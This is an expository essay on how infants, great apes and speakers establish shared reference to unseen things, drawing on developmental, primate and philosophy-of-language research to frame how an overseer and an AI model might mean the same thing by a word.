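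The 24 infants tested at 18 months reliably gave the adult the object she had missed, but did not reliably choose it in the control condition. The result at 12 months was unclear. Even with 48 infants, the two conditions did not differ, because infants tended to choose the third object in both. Tomasello and Haberl concluded from their research as a whole that infants succeed at both ages, but a later experiment gives reason to doubt this. MacPherson and Moore, whose work Moll and Kadipasaoglu (2013) discuss in *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking*, added an object that was new to the infant but familiar to the adult. When the adult excitedly asked for a toy, 13-month-olds chose the object that was new to themselves, while 19-month-olds chose the one that was new to her.

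Infants also adjust their pointing to what the other person knows. Meng and Hashiya (2014), in *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States*, had 16 infants aged 13 to 18 months play with one object with an experimenter and with another while she was away. Both objects then appeared behind her back. In 66 percent of the trials in which infants pointed, they first pointed to the object she did not know. This preference disappeared in a control experiment in which she knew neither object. By contrast, when 18-month-olds and an adult could both see photographs of toys, the infants pointed more often to toys they had played with together with the adult. Infants may tend to point out what is new to the other person when that person cannot see it, and what is shared when they both can.

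Toddlers can also use an earlier conversation to work out what an adult is referring to. Moll and Kadipasaoglu describe a study by Ganea and Saylor in which an adult searched for something absent, such as a toy puppy, and then said she knew where "it" was. She led the infant to a cabinet containing the puppy and another object and asked, "Can you get it for me?" Infants of 15 and 18 months picked the puppy. If a different adult made the request, they chose at random. The 15-month-olds succeeded only when the request came immediately, whereas the 18-month-olds still succeeded after two and a half minutes. In related work by Saylor and Ganea, 17-month-olds understood a request for an absent object only if the object had stayed in its old location.

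An infant who wants something absent can point to where it used to be. In *The social-cognitive basis of infants' reference to absent entities*, Bohn, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) played a game in which 12-month-olds pointed to objects on two plates, received them and dropped them into a noisy container. Infants preferred balls to wooden blocks. When the balls ran out, one plate was empty and the other held blocks. Only someone who had seen balls on the empty plate would understand pointing to it as a request for a ball.

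In an experiment with 64 infants, only 21 of 181 points went to the plate that was now empty. If the adult had seen what was on it earlier, infants pointed there more often when its contents had differed from the objects still in view. They made no such distinction with an adult who had not seen the contents. But that adult had also never fetched new objects, so infants may have doubted that she could. Two further experiments, each with 80 infants, removed this confound by using the same helpful adult, who either had or had not seen the balls on the plate in the latest round. Infants pointed to the empty plate somewhat more often when she had seen them, but the difference was only a trend in one experiment and just reached statistical significance in the other.

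If this modest effect is real, displaced reference can begin before infants have words for absent things, which they start to use at around 18 months. The effect also suggests that common ground can be simpler than an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. Bohn and a co-author have proposed that common ground starts with expecting people to act sensibly given what they have experienced with you.

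Doing things with an adult seems to greatly help infants recognize what she knows. In experiments that Moll and Kadipasaoglu review, 14-month-olds could tell which objects an adult knew if they had explored the objects with her, but not if they had only watched her handle them. Two-year-olds knew that an adult was unfamiliar with a toy if she had been out of the room, but they acted as if she knew it when she had been in the room behind a barrier that blocked her view. Young children apparently find it easier to keep track of a shared past than to work out what someone can see.

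An overseer and a model could build a shared past by working through examples together. But the infants had an advantage because they had seen, or could soon see, everything they referred to. A child who remembers balls on a plate does not have to imagine a kind of thing that human senses cannot detect.

### Human gaze and robot gaze

In a 2013 study, Yuko Okumura and colleagues tested whether infants expect an object to appear where a robot looks. Infants aged 10 and 12 months watched a person or a robot turn to look towards a place, while an eye tracker recorded whether the infants looked there in anticipation of an object. Both age groups followed the gaze of the person and the robot. The 12-month-olds predicted that an object would appear when the person looked, but not when the robot did. The 10-month-olds made no such prediction for either. In related work by the same group, 12-month-olds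 also learned more about an object when a person had looked at it than when the robot had.

Older infants show a similar difference. Çetinçelik and colleagues describe 18-month-olds who followed a robot's gaze but learned the names of new objects only from a person. In the eye-tracking study *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, 32 infants watched a person or a humanoid robot act on a target while looking towards it or away from it. The person's gaze direction had more influence than the robot's on how much the infants looked at the target.

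People who follow another person's gaze usually expect to find something there. Infants followed the robot's gaze without that expectation, so an infant who follows a machine's gaze does not necessarily treat the machine as referring to anything. A machine can therefore meet part of the second condition for shared reference, attention-directing, without the other party taking its behaviour as communication.

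The infants had spent a year around people who often looked at interesting things, and had probably never encountered a robot. The robot on the screen also gave them little reason to think it was addressing anyone, so the result does not show that infants think machines cannot communicate. When Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues added speech to the robot's gaze in *Can infants use robot gaze for object learning?*, 12-month-olds paid more attention to the object it looked at and processed it more thoroughly.

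Infants may also be more likely to follow a robot's gaze after seeing it interact with an adult. Scientific American reported an experiment by Andrew Meltzoff in which one group of 18-month-olds watched an adult and a robot play a game of copying each other, while another group saw the robot stay still. When the robot later turned towards a toy, 13 of the 16 infants who had watched the game followed its gaze, compared with 3 of 16 in the other group. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* likewise concludes that toddlers may understand a robot's gaze as referring to something when the robot speaks or has interacted with adults.

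All these experiments measured what infants expected of the robot. The infants based their expectations only on speech and a copying game, so they would have behaved the same whether or not the robot represented the toy at all. Likewise, how an adult talks to a fluent AI model doesn't show whether the model represents what the adult is referring to.

### Reading intentions or learning what to expect

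On a rich interpretation, infants understand early that people mean to tell them about things. The best-known version is Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy. It holds that infants are born sensitive to signals that someone is addressing them, such as eye contact, the sing-song speech adults use with babies and the infant's own name. These signals prepare infants to learn about whatever the adult refers to next.

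*Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (Senju and Csibra, 2008) supported the theory by showing that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after eye contact or infant-directed speech, but not reliably after something that only caught their attention. *Understanding the referential nature of looking* (2008) found that infants looked longer at a face whose eyes moved towards objects than at one whose eyes moved away from them, but again only after a period of eye contact.

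Later experiments have weakened that support. Çetinçelik and colleagues list several in which six-month-olds followed gaze after any sufficiently striking action, whether or not it was communicative. In another, 20-month-olds followed an adult's gaze just as well when colourful moving dots covered the adult's eyes. An earlier study had suggested that nine-month-olds remember what an object is if someone greets them and points to it, but remember where it is if someone silently reaches for it. Okumura's group tried to reproduce this and found the effect of pointing but not of reaching.

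Simpler accounts hold that infants learn to follow certain movements because those movements often lead to something interesting, which requires no insight into other minds. In 2006 Yukie Nagai and colleagues used reinforcement to train a robot to follow gaze. Infants may not even need to follow gaze to share attention. Chen Yu and Linda Smith recorded infants aged 11 to 24 months playing with their parents, and found that the pairs could attend to the same toy without the infants following their parents' eyes. The infants watched the hands holding the toys, and the parents tended to be looking at those toys too.

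Other work from Yu's group suggests that an infant's sustained attention to an object matters more for learning words than looking at it together with a parent. At nine months, sustained attention predicted later vocabulary whether or not the parent was looking too. Joint attention predicted it only if the infant also kept attending to the object.

The two kinds of account explain the main results differently:

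| Result | If infants read communicative intentions | If infants learn what usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| At 12 months, an empty space is surprising after a point but not after a chime | Pointing tells them that there is something to find | Pointing has often led to objects, and chimes have not |
| At 12 months, they predict an object after human gaze but not robot gaze | They do not take the silent robot to be communicating | They have long experience of people and none of robots |
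| Six-month-olds follow gaze after striking actions that are not communicative | This is hard to explain if only communicative signals count | Anything that draws attention to the face will do |
| Infants and parents coordinate by watching hands | This is possible, but the account does not predict it | Hands are easy to see and move the toys |
| At 18 months, they hand over the toy that is new to the adult | They work out which toy she means | They remember who has played with what, and that people get excited about new things |

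Infants' habit of watching hands explains much about how they share reference to visible toys, but little about hidden ones. In Moll and Tomasello's study, the adult looked behind barriers without touching anything there. The lean account is hardest to apply to tasks in which the scene is the same and only the adult's past differs, as in Bohn and colleagues' later experiments. Even there, an infant might remember that this adult and those balls go together, without thinking about what she knows. That memory would still have to be about a particular person, so a general habit of following points or glances is not enough to explain the results.

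Çetinçelik and colleagues favour a gradual change. Gaze begins as a cue that attracts attention, and between about 9 and 12 months infants come to treat it as referring to something. They do not use it to learn words as adults do until around 24 months. Rohlfing, Grimminger and Lüke (2017), in *An Interactive View on the Development of Deictic Pointing in Infancy*, suggest how other people might bring about such a change in pointing. Parents respond to a baby's movements as if they were communicative before the baby intends them that way, and they respond to some more than others. A ten-month-old looking at a picture book may point with a finger or with the nose, but parents respond only to the finger. On this view, two parties can begin to share reference before both intend to communicate, because one can acquire that intention from the way the other responds.

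## What do great apes show about the abilities that reference to unseen things needs?

Infants acquire most of the abilities that shared reference might need within a year or so, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. Great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) are a useful comparison because they seem to have only some of these abilities. Many captive apes start pointing, without training, at food they want a person to give them. If an ape can ask for something it cannot see by pointing, asking for unseen things does not require the abilities that apes lack.

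### Asking for food that has gone

A customer at a buffet can ask for more cashew chicken by pointing at the empty tray. Liszkowski, Schäfer and colleagues used this example in *Prelinguistic Infants, but Not Chimpanzees, Communicate About Absent Entities* (2009) to argue that displaced reference does not require words. They tested whether 32 twelve-month-olds and 16 chimpanzees could make the same kind of request.

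Each participant first watched one adult ask another for things. The second adult kept attractive things (toys for the infants, food for the chimpanzees) on one platform and dull things, such as paper towels or bedding, on another. The participant then took the first adult's place, and the platform for attractive things was now empty. In one condition, the second adult had just put another toy or piece of food under that platform, out of sight. In the other, she had put nothing there.

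About as many infants pointed to the platform when the toy was gone (9 of 16) as when it was underneath (10 of 16). Nine of the 16 chimpanzees pointed when the food was underneath, but only three when it was gone. Each of those three did so once, after pointing elsewhere and being reminded that the adult could fetch more. Every participant who had not pointed in the test pointed when a wanted object was in plain view, so the chimpanzees' results were not just due to a lack of interest. Liszkowski and colleagues concluded that displaced reference evolved only after the human line split from the other apes, about six million years ago.

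Lyn, Russell and colleagues (2014) objected in *Apes Communicate about Absent and Displaced Objects* that the food was not really absent. The adult kept it in a container under the table, at her feet, and the chimpanzees had seen her put it there. In that condition the chimpanzees pointed towards the middle of the table 9.2 times on average, compared with 2.0 times when there was food under the platform. They may have been pointing at the food's actual location or at the adult, who sat in the same direction. The comparison between infants and chimpanzees was also uneven, because the original researchers invited only infants whose parents said they pointed but did not select the chimpanzees this way.

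Lyn and colleagues tested nine chimpanzees and four bonobos known to point. The experimenter kept food in a cooler on one side and repeatedly moved pieces to a clear container on the other side before giving them to the apes. In the test trials, the container stayed empty. The experimenter either returned the food to the cooler or gave it to a colleague, who carried it out of the room. When the food was in the cooler, 10 of the 13 apes pointed to the empty container at least once without first pointing at the experimenter or elsewhere. Nine did so when the food was outside the room.

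By the standard that Liszkowski and colleagues applied to infants, these apes were referring to absent food. But every trial ended with the experimenter putting food in the container and giving it to the ape, so the apes could have learned that pointing at containers leads to food. An ape that had learned this could point without thinking of any particular food.

### Why a visible alternative matters

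Pointing at an empty plate could mean "Give me a grape" or only "Do something". Bohn, Call and Tomasello (2015), in *Communication about absent entities in great apes and human infants*, argued that neither earlier experiment could distinguish these meanings. A request for something in particular should depend on what else is available, so they gave their participants a reasonable alternative.

The researchers tested 36 apes from all four kinds of great ape. Each ape faced two plates, each with three pieces of food, and pointed to get one piece at a time. The food was either grapes or a less popular food, which was carrot for most apes and apple for the rest. All the apes preferred grapes, but training had shown that they would also ask for the other food and eat it when nothing else was on offer. When a plate ran out, the experimenter refilled it with the same food from a supply outside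 the room. After two refills he stopped and waited, leaving the ape with one empty plate and one that still held food.

In some sessions both plates had held the same food, and in others one had held grapes and the other carrot or apple. The researchers repeated the experiment with 35 of the apes. They also ran a similar one with 40 twelve-month-olds, who could ask for balls or for less attractive wooden blocks.

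| Participants | Points to the empty plate when the plates had held different things | Points to the empty plate when they had held the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| 36 apes | 14 | 2 |
| 35 of the same apes, tested again | 15 | 3 |
| 40 infants | 14 | 6 |

In the first experiment, 13 of the 14 pointing gestures in the middle column were toward a plate that had held grapes. In the infants' experiment, 13 of 14 were toward a plate that had held balls.

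Habit cannot easily explain this pattern. Suppose an ape sees an empty plate and a plate of carrot in two sessions. The plates look the same both times, but the ape remembers that the empty plate had held grapes in one session and carrot in the other. An ape would point at the empty plate equally often in both sessions if it had a habit of pointing at empty plates, kept pointing where it had last received food, or merely disliked carrot. The apes also had little chance to learn that pointing at an empty plate worked, because the experimenter had never rewarded it during training and most apes that did it in the test did so only once.

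The apes became much less selective when neither plate had any food left. When one plate had held grapes and the other carrot or apple, they pointed to the former grape plate 21 times and to the other plate 20 times. Infants showed no reliable preference either. The two earlier experiments were similar, in that the only alternative was something unattractive or another place without visible food, so this result suggests that much of the pointing in them could have been a general request for food or toys. But apes that had already asked for an absent grape did not take part in these extra trials, so the result does not weaken the evidence from those apes.

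Requests for absent food were rare. In the first experiment, the apes pointed 337 times, but only 16 of those points were to an empty plate, and none of the 16 came from the four gorillas. Most apes settled for the carrot or apple. The apes also had more training than the infants, so the totals do not show whether apes or infants do this more readily. Bohn and colleagues also acknowledge that an ape may have been thinking only of something better than the food it could see, without picturing a grape.

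Apes can also track a hidden object while someone moves it, but they have struggled to follow more than one at a time, according to experiments discussed in *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*. They can learn about hidden things from representations of them. In *Chimpanzees utilize video as reference in a spatiotemporally distant search*, chimpanzees used a video to find food hidden somewhere else.

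### What the partner has seen

As with the infants who wanted balls, pointing at an empty plate works only if the partner knows what was on it. In *The Role of Past Interactions in Great Apes’ Communication About Absent Entities*, Bohn, Call and Tomasello tested whether 35 apes took this into account. Once a plate was empty, the experimenter left. Ten seconds later, either the same person or a different one came in. The two people were a man who had often fetched more food in the earlier study and a woman who never had. Whoever came in might or might not have seen what had been on the plate.

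Apes pointed to the empty plate more often if the person had seen what it had held. They also asked the man for missing grapes more often than they asked the woman. But they did not combine what the person had seen with who the person was. They asked the man for grapes even when he had not seen any and so could not know what they wanted. The same man always played the helpful role, so something else about him may have influenced the apes. The experiment also varied only what the partner knew, so it did not test common ground in the full sense.

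Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested more directly whether apes point because their partner lacks information. Three male bonobos each watched one experimenter hide a treat under one of three cups. A second experimenter, whose job was to find the treat, sat behind a barrier. In 24 trials he watched the hiding through a window in the barrier, and in another 24 the barrier was solid. Once the barrier was removed, he looked over the cups, wondered aloud where the treat was, and waited ten seconds whatever the bonobo did.

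The bonobos pointed more often and sooner when their partner had not seen the food being hidden. Their odds of pointing were more than three times as high in those trials. They usually chose the right cup whether or not the partner knew where the food was. One bonobo, Nyota, also pointed more when an uninformed partner was present than when nobody was, which suggests that Nyota was not just reaching for the food. Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can represent another's ignorance while keeping in mind what they know themselves.

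Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replied that the bonobos could have learned when pointing helps them get a treat. They had no need to point in practice trials, because a partner who had seen the hiding always found the treat for them. The trials with a window looked much like practice, so the bonobos may have kept behaving as they had there. In trials with a solid barrier, a bonobo that did nothing got the treat only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye had reported no sign of learning during the test, but that does not rule out habits the bonobos formed in practice or over years with people. In an earlier study by Tauzin and co-authors, apes and infants both adjusted how they pointed in a new task, but only the infants did so to help a partner who lacked information.

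Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence their partner but doubt that the bonobos thought of him as ignorant. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner bangs on the window and points at the key, without any idea what the stranger knows. A bonobo may likewise point because it has no expectation about what its partner will do. They suggest testing whether apes understand ignorance by seeing whether the apes expect an ignorant person to look for information, or are surprised when such a person finds a treat among 50 hiding places on the first try.

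Townrow and Krupenye (2025) agreed in *Reply to Royka and Santos* that their experiment alone could not rule out this possibility. They still think their own interpretation fits better with other studies, some of which suggest that apes can keep track of what others believe.

The disagreement matters more for what apes understand about minds than for what they can communicate. The prisoner shows the stranger where the key is by pointing, even though the prisoner has no view about what the stranger knows. A gesture can therefore inform someone even if the person or animal making it hasn't considered that the recipient lacks the information.

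### Kanzi and the pretend juice

One of the three bonobos was Kanzi, who had learned to communicate with people through a keyboard of symbols. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested whether he could keep track of something that did not exist. The experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one cup back into the jug, and asked, "Where's the juice?" Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have been full in 34 of 50 trials, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). Guessing would have given about 25. He had been right in all 18 trials with real juice.

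Bastos told Science Friday that nobody rewarded Kanzi in the pretend trials or told him whether he was right, because doing so might have trained him to give the expected answer. Kanzi did not seem to think the pretend juice was real. When the researchers let him choose between a cup of real juice and one they had only pretended to fill, he chose the real juice 77.8 percent of the time, ScienceBlog's *the bonobo who can pretend* reports. In a version with a pretend grape, he was right in 68.9 percent of 45 trials, including the first.

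If Bastos and Krupenye are right, Kanzi could follow a question about juice that did not exist, using only actions that he and the experimenter had both watched. But Daniel Povinelli, a biologist at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, told Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* that Kanzi may only have noticed which cup the researcher had left alone. The choice between real and pretend juice does not settle this, because Kanzi could recognise the real juice without imagining any in the other cup.

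Bastos and Krupenye claim little more than that an ape can have this ability, which a single animal is enough to show. Kanzi's results cannot establish how many apes have it, or whether his unusual upbringing gave him the ability or just made it possible to test. He died in March 2025, so nobody can test him again. He was also one of only three bonobos in the experiment on ignorance, so its result is not fully independent evidence about apes in general.

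### Do apes share attention or only make use of it?

Researchers broadly agree that apes communicate on purpose. Tomasello and Call (2018), in *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, describe chimpanzees that repeat a gesture until they get a response, try another if it fails, and walk round to face someone who is looking the other way. An ape that moves to face the other must understand to some degree that a gesture works only if the other sees it.

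Tomasello argues that apes nevertheless do not share attention as humans do. He and a colleague let chimpanzees watch a video with a person who either looked at them as the video started or did not. Afterwards, the chimpanzees stayed equally close to the person whether or not the person had looked at them. Children in the same situation came closer to someone who had looked at them, as if the look meant they had watched the video together rather than just at the same time.

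Tomasello also argues that apes lack the motive to inform others or to share interest with them, which one-year-olds show when they point at a passing dog. He and Malinda Carpenter observed three young chimpanzees raised by people, and never saw them hold up an object to show it or point something out just to share interest in it. In many experiments, a person pointed to one of two buckets to show where food was, and apes failed to choose that bucket even if they had looked at it. Tomasello thinks this is because they do not work out that the person intends them to know where the food is.

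Apes and infants also differ in where they stand when they ask for something. In *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies*, infants often stood in front of an adult and pointed to a distant reward. Apes preferred to gesture close to the reward, even where the adult could not see them. When apes did point to a distant reward, it made no difference whether the adult was paying attention. But the evidence that infants took the adult's attention into account was marginal, so this part of the contrast is weak.

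David Leavens, one of Lyn's co-authors, and others attribute such differences largely to the apes' lives and to how researchers test them. Infants grow up among people who point things out to them, while the apes they are compared with are often adults from zoos or laboratories. Lyn and colleagues note that about half of chimpanzees in institutions point, whereas all language-trained apes do. In their own experiment, the chimpanzees often gave up when the food was no longer in the room, but the bonobos always kept gesturing. The bonobos' carers had often brought food back when asked, so the bonobos had reason to expect gesturing to work.

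Lyn and colleagues also suspect a bias in how researchers interpret results. In one experiment, chimpanzees used a person's gaze to find food more successfully than young children did, and the researchers took this as a sign that the chimpanzees understood seeing less well than the children. Human adults later behaved more like the chimpanzees than like the children. *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?* adds that some apes can pick out objects by their spoken names, and describes it as odd that an animal could do this but not understand pointing.

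A recent experiment supports the criticism of test conditions. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) hid tools for getting food in one of two boxes and gave each of nine sanctuary chimpanzees a key that could open only one. When a person silently looked and pointed at the right box, the chimpanzees chose it in 53 percent of trials, which is about chance. When the person also called the chimpanzee's name and imitated the grunts chimpanzees make over food, they chose the right box in 73 percent. When the person looked and grunted but didn't point or call the chimpanzee's name, they chose the right box in 46 percent.

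For comparison, children in similar tasks have scored 64 percent at 14 months and 77 percent at 18 months. Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can understand a helpful intention once someone has their attention, and that they failed earlier tests through inattention rather than a lack of understanding. The result weakens the argument from those earlier failures. But a chimpanzee that is paying attention might follow an arm to a box without thinking that the person means to tell it anything. The researchers also did not test calling the chimpanzee's name with gaze but no pointing, so they cannot be sure that the pointing made the difference. Only three of the nine chimpanzees did clearly better than chance when scored individually.

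The experiment gives less support to the idea that apes need to be raised among humans, because these chimpanzees had not been. Melis and colleagues also cite a study of 138 chimpanzees in which rearing history had no effect on a similar task. Apes may need to learn that people are worth attending to, but they seem able to learn this without being brought up like children.

Researchers have not settled whether apes want to inform others. Lyn and colleagues cite language-trained apes that used symbols to comment on past events, plans and things out of view. Tomasello thinks these apes were only naming something they associated with the situation. In the wild, Catherine Crockford and colleagues found that chimpanzees called more when group members did not know about a nearby snake. Callers get no food for such a warning, so it is better evidence of a motive to inform than pointing at a treat.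 But Townrow and Krupenye caution that the callers may have been reacting to their companions' behaviour or may simply have been more agitated.

### Which conditions can come apart

The evidence from apes is weakest for the repair condition. Apes persist when a gesture fails, but they may not realise that the recipient has misunderstood. In an experiment that Tomasello describes, apes pointed at food, and a person either looked at the food and did nothing or looked at the wrong object. The apes reacted the same way to the refusal and to the misunderstanding.

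| Condition | What apes manage | What they lack or may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contact | They remember food they saw earlier and can follow a hidden object as it moves | They have trouble with several hidden objects |
| Attention-directing | They get a person's attention and point to food | They may not check that the person has found the right thing |
| Common categories | They distinguish grapes from carrot, as the experimenter does | They may think of an absent grape only as "something better" |
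| Communicative intention | They mean to get a response | Researchers dispute whether they want others to recognise their intention, or recognise it in others |
| Common ground | They respond to what a partner has seen and has fetched before | They did not combine these facts, and nobody has shown that they know the knowledge is mutual |
| Repair | They repeat a gesture or try another | They did not treat a misunderstanding differently from a refusal |

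Apes can therefore ask for a particular kind of absent food, such as a grape, by pointing at an empty plate, though it is unclear whether they have joint attention in the strict sense, a motive to inform, or any sense of having been misunderstood. Tomasello accepts that apes refer if reference means directing someone's attention to a thing, but he thinks that perhaps only humans do if it means inviting someone to attend to the thing together.

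This works largely because the experimenter remembers what was on the plate, assumes that the ape wants more of it, and fetches it. One party can make up for much of what the other lacks if it knows what the gesture could be about. The experimenter knew this because he had filled the plates himself. An overseer asking about the vault is in a weaker position because they do not know what the model's data contain.

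A request also has a result that both parties can see. An ape that asks for a grape and gets a piece of carrot can object, even if it does not understand how the mistake happened. The overseer who asks whether the diamond is safe wants information, but cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is true.

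## Can words secure shared reference where shared perception is impossible?

The infants and apes in these experiments asked for things they had seen or could soon see. Words let people discuss things they will never see, such as Napoleon in a history class or electrons in a physics class. If words can give people shared reference in such cases, an overseer and a model might both mean the diamond by "diamond" without ever perceiving it together.

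### Names handed from speaker to speaker

According to a view associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker connects with it. Two people would then share reference to Napoleon if their descriptions fitted the same man. Saul Kripke objected in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, that speakers often know too little for this view to work. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist can still ask where Feynman taught, although "a famous physicist" fits many other people.

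A name can also refer to someone when the speaker's only information about that person is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, "Peano" still refers to Peano, so Luke says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel.

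On Kripke's account, someone first fixes what a name refers to by pointing at the thing or describing it. Parents name a baby and talk about her to friends, the friends mention her to others, and the name spreads along a chain of speakers. A speaker at the far end still refers to her, even if he has forgotten where he heard the name. Kripke added that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A man who gives the name "Napoleon" to his pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

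Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that a name can change its referent without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and applied the name to the island, and later speakers followed him. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers connect with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island.

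Hilary Putnam's essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) explains how people can share words for kinds of things they cannot recognise. Putnam admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech. Yet if he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech, he would have been wrong, so the two words referred to different trees even when he used them. He relied on experts who can tell the trees apart, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour. Two people who know nothing about trees can share reference to elms by deferring to the same experts, but neither can pick out an elm for the other or notice if the other mistakes a beech for one.

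Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" while referring to different liquids. So comparing what is in two people's minds is not enough to show that they refer to the same thing.

### Naming a planet before finding it

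Fixing reference by description works even for things that nobody has identified. Kripke's example was Neptune. When Urbain Le Verrier calculated the unseen planet's position in 1846, he could have introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, although the name came just after the sighting. The description only picks out the planet and doesn't define the name, since Neptune would still have been Neptune if something had knocked it off course a million years ago and it had never disturbed Uranus. With such a name, astronomers could have argued about the planet's mass or told a colleague where to look before anyone had seen it.

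Seeing the planet was neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Galileo recorded Neptune in his notebooks in the winter of 1612 to 1613 but took it for a star. A companion at his telescope would probably have made the same mistake.

A name introduced by description can fail to refer to anything without anyone noticing. In 1859 Le Verrier tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the irregularity in 1915. Astronomers who discussed Vulcan had understood each other even though the name referred to nothing.

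Whether a description succeeds in referring also depends on how much it includes. Le Verrier calculated that the planet's average distance from the Sun was about 36 times the Earth's, but the true figure is about 30. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, argued in 1847 that the planet astronomers had found was not the one that had been calculated, and that its discovery was a happy accident. The name "Neptune" referred to the planet they found if it meant whatever was disturbing Uranus, but it referred to nothing if it also required the calculated orbit.

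David Lewis set out a general method for such cases in "How to Define Theoretical Terms" (1970). Suppose a theory introduces one new term, n, and otherwise uses only familiar words. Write the whole theory as a single sentence T(n), then replace the new term with a variable. The result is

∃x T(x),

which contains no new word and states that something plays the role the theory describes. Lewis defined the new term as the name of that thing:

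n = the one x such that T(x).

The method also works for several terms at once, because a theory can describe how unknown things relate to each other as well as to familiar things. In Lewis's 1972 example, a detective says that X, Y and Z plotted a murder and describes what each did. His listeners learn from the story what "X" stands for without yet knowing who X is. Lewis also allowed a term to name something that nearly fits the theory, so "Neptune" could still name the planet despite Le Verrier's error.

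An overseer could try this in the vault by using "the fault" to name whatever is making the camera image differ from what an undisturbed camera would show. The overseer and the model could then discuss the fault before either knew whether it was a painted screen or a cut cable. But this works only if exactly one thing fits the description and both parties already share the familiar words in it, such as "camera" and "image". Some shared words are unavoidable because, as the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928, a description that gives only a pattern of relations, without specifying the relations, fits any large enough collection of things. Lewis's method can therefore extend shared reference to new things only when the parties already have some shared reference.

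### What blind people know about colour

Astronomers who had never seen Neptune could all see Uranus. Colour is a harder test, because people blind from birth may never have perceived any colour. John Locke wrote of a blind man who, after much study, declared that he understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that blind people could not really understand colours, though they could learn facts about them.

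Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this idea in "Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults" (2021). They questioned sighted adults and adults blind from birth about three kinds of object: natural things such as bananas, artefacts whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, and artefacts whose colour has no function, such as cars. Participants said what colour the objects usually are, how likely two objects of the same kind are to have the same colour, and why. They were also asked about invented objects, so that they could not rely on facts they had heard.

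Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they reasoned the same way about the invented objects. They also gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Kim, Bedny and colleagues concluded that people learn a common understanding of how colour works more readily through conversation than they learn individual facts about it.

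Blind and sighted people can mean the same property by "red" and share much of their reasoning about it. But blind people do not experience red and cannot recognise it unaided. If someone painted a town's stop signs green overnight, its blind residents would not know until they learned of the change from a sighted person or a device.

These results are encouraging because an overseer is in a similar position to a blind person when only the model can detect something. But a blind person can ask many sighted people, who learned colour words by looking at the same things together and can correct each other, so the blind person still relies on other people's shared perception. The overseer may have only one model to ask, and perhaps nobody has compared the model's words with the hidden feature.

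### Can a model's words inherit their referents?

Language models learn words mainly from text, and some researchers doubt that learning from text can connect the words to the world. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people. It learns to imitate how they use "coconut", but it has never encountered a coconut. Bender and Koller argued that it cannot know what the word means, and that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning either.

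Mandelkern and Linzen reply that reference, at least, demands less than this. They compare Luke's message about Peano with a trail of ants that happens to spell the same sentence. The trail is not about anybody, because no history of use connects it to Peano. A model's training texts are like the sentence Luke read, because people wrote them using names whose history of use leads back to the people named. Luke cannot trace that history any more than the model can.

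They conclude cautiously that the argument removes one reason to deny that models' words refer. They think the central issue is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does, and they take its fluent conversation as some evidence that it does. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learns to use the screen well, they expect most people to accept that he can refer to Peano. But readers will naturally assume that Izzy means what he writes because he is human, so a sceptic could accept that he refers and still doubt that a model does.

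### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base their objection on Kripke's condition that someone who borrows a name must intend to defer to its earlier users. They argue that a model cannot intend this. In their view, the intention need not be a conscious decision. Someone who reads about Peano defers because he acquires a concept of Peano from what he reads, and that concept explains how he later uses the name. A model, they argue, has only learned to predict tokens, which are fragments of text. They conclude that its outputs have no meaning except what readers project onto them, as a walker might read a sentence in an ant's trail.

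They also argue that only a speaker's intentions can settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says it is a bat. Most people would judge her statement false, so "bat" must have referred to the animal she had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in either sense, so nothing in the model could determine which sense is meant.

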